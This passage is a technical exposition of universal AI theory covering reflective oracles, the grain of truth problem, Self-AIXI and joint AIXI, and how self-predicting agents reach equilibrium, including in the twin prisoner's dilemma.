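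When a partial oracle passes, the search looks for an extension that adds one query, halves the grid spacing and changes each earlier answer by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes, the search backtracks and tries another partial oracle. It never runs out of candidates, because a reflective oracle exists by a fixed-point theorem, and rounding its answers to the grid at any level gives a partial oracle that passes. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the search changes its choice there only finitely many times. The answers therefore converge, and their limit is a reflective oracle.

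Once the search has revised level 20 for the last time, the first twenty answers are within 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of their final values. But nobody can know which revision is the last, because a contradiction may appear only when some program halts after a billion steps, and nobody can tell in advance whether that program will halt.

No better search could provide an error bound for any reflective oracle. With such a bound, a program could compute the oracle's answer to a question about that program to within 1/3, without consulting the oracle, and then output the opposite. The program would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An estimate to within 1/3 would distinguish the two, so the oracle's answer would always be wrong.

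Limit-computability is a weak guarantee in practice. Even the halting problem is limit-computable, since a program can answer "runs forever" and change its answer if the program it is checking stops. The search is also far too slow to be practical, because with two symbols and *k* = 10 there are already about 10³⁰ partial oracles.

Wyeth and colleagues extended the search to any finite alphabet (Theorem 43). With more than two symbols, each query must also specify a symbol, and each symbol has its own cut-off. The cut-offs for each program and history must sum to one. Three separate oracles for three actions might give cut-offs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2 and so do not define a strategy. The search therefore also checks that the answers so far are compatible with a total of one.

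Players may have different sets of actions, and environments produce observations and payoffs instead of actions. Wyeth and colleagues therefore give each symbol a type and require the cut-offs to sum to one within each type. Giving each type its own oracle would not be enough, because each oracle would have to answer queries about programs that call the other oracles. The 2016 paper implicitly encoded everything in bits, which works but requires writing out every algorithm bit by bit.

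Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is limit-computable only in versions that need only come within ε of the best expected reward. Ties are one obstacle to the exact version, because successive estimates may alternate forever over which action is ahead. A version that allows an error of ε can keep its choice until the other action is clearly ahead. A player with a limit-computable reflective oracle does not need this tolerance, because the oracle can randomise between tied actions and the search converges on the probability of each. She can therefore be exactly Bayes-optimal, even with a simplicity prior, and still be limit-computable. However, her environments differ from AIXI's, because the oracle assigns the probabilities that AIXI's programs leave unassigned when they fail to halt.

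### One oracle for everyone

All these results assume that every player consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for players who cooperate at least partly, such as members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

There are many reflective oracles, and players who use different ones can fail to coordinate. Consider two drivers who meet once on a narrow road and must both keep left or both keep right. Both options are equilibria, and each comes from some reflective oracle. If one driver's oracle selects left and the other's selects right, they crash even though each made an optimal choice according to their own oracle.

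Repeated play does not always correct the mismatch, because one player's list may not contain the other's strategy. If a program never halts, a reflective oracle can assign all of its probability in any way. One player's oracle can therefore encode an uncomputable sequence of moves that no program with the other's oracle can reproduce. Every strategy that an ordinary program can estimate is computable with every reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other strategies are too.

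Two players could arrive at the same oracle by running the same search, using the same list of queries and trying candidates in the same order. But then they must already share a convention, and their partial oracles may still disagree at any given moment if one player has a faster computer. Kosoy made a similar objection to the 2016 paper. She expected that realistic, bounded versions of reflective oracles would not be unique either, and argued that a shared oracle fixes an equilibrium for every possible game in advance, whereas a realistic account would need something like negotiation.

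Kusum's work offers partial help when the oracles differ. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns any computable limits on the probability of the next bit, even if no program with that oracle could generate the whole sequence. For example, if an opponent with a different oracle moves unpredictably in odd rounds but repeats each move in the next round, the predictor will learn to expect the repetition. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the forecast will be outside the permitted range by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,500 rounds on average. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern. But Kusum's theorem covers only prediction, and doesn't show that players with different oracles converge to equilibrium.

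One might instead look for a rule that picks out a single oracle. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, does not discuss reflective oracles but studies a related problem, in which forecasts influence what they predict. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors react to the answer. If the forecaster announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the probability of success will match the announcement, so a forecaster who must give one number has to choose the startup's chance of success.

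Heitzig's forecaster reports a set of probabilities instead. The set must consist of exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on all or any part of it. A smallest such set always exists, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between sets. In the example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the forecaster gives no answer, and the smallest set contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling probability gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

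By analogy, such a rule could remove the arbitrary choice between reflective oracles, but it would not coordinate the players. A driver who learns only that the other driver will keep left with some probability between 0 and 1 still doesn't know which side to take. Best responses in the theory of Wyeth and colleagues require a single probability for each event, so players who received sets of probabilities would need a different decision rule, such as Kosoy's minimax regret.

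## Whether an agent should also predict itself

The players in the theorems so far form beliefs about the game and about one another, but not about themselves. A player works out her best action and takes it, as AIXI does. AIXI stands outside its environment, sending it actions and receiving percepts (observations and payoffs), like a person playing a video game. On this view, an agent needs a grain of truth only about the world and the other players.

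The opposing view is that the agent is part of its world, so it also needs a grain of truth about its own actions. Other players predict it, damage to its hardware can change what it does, and similar programs may be running elsewhere. Marcus Hutter has co-written work on both sides.

### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues moved towards the second view with Self-AIXI, proposed in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead keeps a second mixture, over the strategies it might be following, and uses it to forecast its later actions. For each action available now, it estimates the payoff from taking that action and then behaving as forecast, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Some practical learning systems work in a similar way. Because searching takes a lot of computation, they train a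 model to imitate the results of past searches and use it to guide later ones.

Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead, but its planning effectively deepens as its self-model improves. Once the model has learned that the agent always takes the best action one step ahead, planning one more step amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI therefore converges to AIXI. Their argument assumed that the agent's own strategy was in its mixture, but they gave no class of strategies for which this is true. This is the grain of truth problem with the agent's future self in place of an opponent.

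Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle-computable strategies are such a class. The dominant mixture ζ now serves as the self-model. If the environment mixture's probabilities are estimable, Self-AIXI's strategy is oracle-computable by the same method as best responses, so ζ already gives it positive weight (Theorem 30). However, no program can list all the environments whose probabilities are estimable, so the theorem doesn't apply to that class as a whole. Theorem 31 avoids this problem by letting the environments consult the same oracle as the strategies. Sharing an oracle is easier to justify here than between rival players, because both sets of beliefs belong to one agent.

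A second assumption remains, which Catt and colleagues called "reasonable off-policy". It concerns the gap between the best value available and the value the agent expects given its forecast of its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which no action may lead to an expected gap much larger than the one expected under the agent's forecast actions. With a discount of 0.9 per round, the limit is a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11% larger. Discounting then shrinks the gap faster than the choice of action can widen it, so looking ahead over enough rounds shows that the gap must be close to zero.

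Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown the condition to hold for any combination of strategies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues found that it fails for mixtures based on Solomonoff's simplicity prior.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates a problem with self-prediction using an example called "sink or swim". An agent that swims well wants to get from one island to another. Suppose that crossing is worth 1, staying 0.9 and drowning 0. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim. Self-AIXI has to predict what it would do in the water. If it gives a probability of 0.8 to swimming and 0.2 to letting itself sink, jumping has an expected value of only 0.8, so it stays. It would in fact swim once in the water, because swimming is the better action there, but it never jumps and so never finds this out. The off-policy condition in effect requires the agent to know already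 that it would swim.

Random exploration can replace the condition. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) have Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability, and prove that its value eventually stays within ε of the optimum, where ε depends on the exploration rate. The agent might now try any course of action, so it cannot stay wrong about what it would do in the water. But if it acts at random 10% of the time and can only swim or sink, it will sink on 5% of its jumps. Kim and Lee also propose an agent that predicts its own future payoffs directly, without modelling the environment. They cite the reflective-oracle constructions of 2016 and 2025 to show that this agent can have a grain of truth.

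### One belief about actions and percepts

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and apply Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They apply Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's negative result on Solomonoff induction to show that, without an oracle, joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn an environment in which each percept copies the agent's last action.

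A history in this environment might begin 00 11 11 00. AIXI's predictor learns the copying rule whatever the agent does, because it takes the actions as given and hypotheses don't lose weight for failing to predict them. In the joint mixture, hypotheses are weighted by how well they predict both actions and percepts, so one that gets the copying rule right can lose weight to one that predicts the actions better. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some action sequences, the probability the mixture assigns to the next percept being a copy is infinitely often below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

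These sequences are not computable, but neither are the actions of an AIXI-like agent, so the result is a real concern. However, the proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice.

Part of the trouble is that some programs never produce another symbol, so the mixture leaves some probability unassigned. Suppose it gives 0.6 to a copy and 0.1 to the other symbol, leaving 0.3 unassigned. Dividing by the assigned total of 0.7 raises the forecast of a copy to about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this correction, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. It is an open question whether it also learns environments that involve chance.

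Wyeth's proposal, self-reflective AIXI, adds a reflective oracle. The joint mixture then ranges over programs that can query the oracle, including the agent's own strategy. If the environment is also such a program, the mixture contains a hypothesis that generates the true history.

Like Self-AIXI, this agent plans only one step ahead, because an agent that plans its whole future assumes it will carry out the plan. Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

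With an oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference to prediction whether the agent has one joint belief or separate beliefs about itself and its environment. Let ξ(*h*) be the probability that the joint mixture gives to a history *h*. Let ψ(*h*) and ζ(*h*) be the probabilities that the separate mixtures give to the percepts and the actions in *h*. A program with the oracle can combine the separate mixtures, so their product is one of the hypotheses in the joint mixture. If its weight there is *u*, then

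ξ(*h*) ≥ *u* ψ(*h*)ζ(*h*).

Conversely, a program with the oracle can extract the joint mixture's forecasts for percepts alone and for actions alone. These are hypotheses in the two separate mixtures, with weights *v* and *w*, so

ψ(*h*)ζ(*h*) ≥ *vw* ξ(*h*).

If all three weights are 2⁻¹⁰, the joint belief loses at most 10 bits more than the separate beliefs over the whole history, and the separate beliefs lose at most 20 bits more than the joint one. Without an oracle, the second bound can fail, because extracting the forecasts means dividing one lower semicomputable number by another. Even with an oracle, the bounds apply to whole histories, so the two kinds of belief can still give very different forecasts for what would follow an action the agent hardly ever takes.

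Wyeth's main convergence theorem also breaks down over such forecasts. It was meant to show that an agent that trusts itself behaves almost optimally. In a deterministic environment, the agent would come within ε of the optimum if it were sure enough that the true environment and its own strategy generate the history. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He doubts the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special kind of "cooperative" oracle might allow a repair. His notice was still there in May 2026.

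The agent on the island shows why self-trust isn't enough. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it will follow its own strategy, which is to stay. Jumping would contradict that strategy, so its forecast of what would happen after a jump depends entirely on the remaining 0.1%. If most of that 0.1% consists of hypotheses in which it drowns, it stays, and its trust in its own strategy is justified. Being even more certain that it will follow its strategy wouldn't necessarily make it jump.

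### Playing against a copy

Meulemans and colleagues, a team at Google that included Hutter, study agents with a single prior over what they call universes. Each universe contains the agent and everything else, including other agents. The agent updates this prior on its own actions as well as its percepts, so it can learn something about the other agents from what it does. Those agents may resemble it because they came from the same base model or arrived at the same solution to a similar problem.

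A simplicity prior favours universes with such similarities between agents. Describing two agents that share a 100-bit strategy takes little more than 100 bits, while describing two agents with unrelated 100-bit strategies takes about 200. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's strategy always carries some information about its environment.

Whether an agent predicts itself matters most in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where it plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Defecting gives an agent 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice expects the two to match. It therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1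 from defecting, so it cooperates.

The agents can also reach this conclusion without knowing that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues let two identical agents, who each care only about the current round, play the game repeatedly. Each agent starts with some probability that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy was drawn independently. Cooperating gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent player, so an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

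Suppose each agent assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to the other being its copy, so the odds are 1 to 9, and both start by defecting. A copy is certain to match the agent's move. If an independent player would defect half the time, each round of mutual defection doubles the odds, which reach 16 to 9 after four rounds. Both agents cooperate from round 5 onwards. But if an independent player has a 20% chance of defecting forever, the odds can never rise above 5 to 9, and the agents never cooperate.

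In the known games of Wyeth and colleagues, the same players would defect. Each believes that her opponent follows ζ, under which the opponent's action does not depend on her own action in the same round. The difference is smaller in unknown games, where a player's list of environments includes one in which the other player's move copies her own. Meulemans and colleagues show that even an agent with separate beliefs can come to cooperate with its copy in this setting, because it wrongly believes that its own choice causes the other's. Thompson sampling undermines this belief, since two copies that draw their hypotheses independently will sometimes act differently, and a single mismatch refutes the copying hypothesis. By Theorem 24, the two copies must end up almost always defecting.

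Causal decision theorists, who judge an action only by what it causes, object that neither agent's choice affects the other's. Cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate, but does not cause it to. Meulemans and colleagues reply that exact copies cannot make different choices, so an agent that considers defecting should conclude that it is in a universe where its copy defects too. Causal decision theorists can accept this and still insist that, given what the copy actually does, the cooperator would have earned 1 more by defecting. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice, and the convergence theorems cannot settle that question.

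Self-prediction alone does not produce cooperation. An agent with the same prior over universes would still defect if it didn't treat the action it was considering as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

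Nash equilibrium does not describe such agents, so Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's strategy must be a best response to its own beliefs, which may link its action to the others' actions, and those beliefs must correctly predict how play goes. Mutual cooperation between twins qualifies. Each twin believes that if it defected, the other would too, and since neither defects, play never contradicts this belief.

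In repeated games with known payoffs, agents with a grain of truth about their universe converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, provided that their beliefs don't rule out any finite history. In unknown environments, the concept excludes very little. Any combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, because each agent may believe that any deviation would be disastrous. The same is true of the subjective version of Nash equilibrium.

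### An oracle for forecasts

These agents need a class of universes that includes universes containing the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues construct one such class with a reflective oracle and another with a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor. The new oracle answers questions about the forecasts of one universal mixture rather than about a particular program's output. Its definition is circular because the mixture ranges over programs that can consult this same oracle, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists.

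For programs that may never halt, a reflective oracle divides the missing probability between the possible outputs, while the inductor leaves it out, as Solomonoff induction does. But the mixture is built into the inductor, so all agents that use it must have the same prior, whereas agents that share a reflective oracle can have different priors.

Wyeth places the inductor halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He and the Google team arrived independently at the idea of a joint belief with a grain of truth, and he regards the differences between their approaches as fairly technical. One of the team's authors says the team did most of its work before the 2025 paper appeared, and credits that paper with putting reflective oracles on a firmer footing.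 The two groups have since planned to work together.

The inductor also limits planning. Before a program outputs each bit, it must fix the maximum number of queries it will make to the oracle, so an agent can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Two steps are enough for the agent on the island, because it then chooses both to jump and to swim, and its doubts about what it would do in the water no longer matter. More generally, Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that plan further and further ahead, with errors that shrink to zero, converge to approximate equilibrium without the off-policy condition.

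But the further ahead an agent plans, the more it assumes it will control its own future actions. The robot at the nuclear site would again enter the irradiated rooms, planning to behave properly. Wyeth writes that "there seem to be some inherent tradeoffs here."
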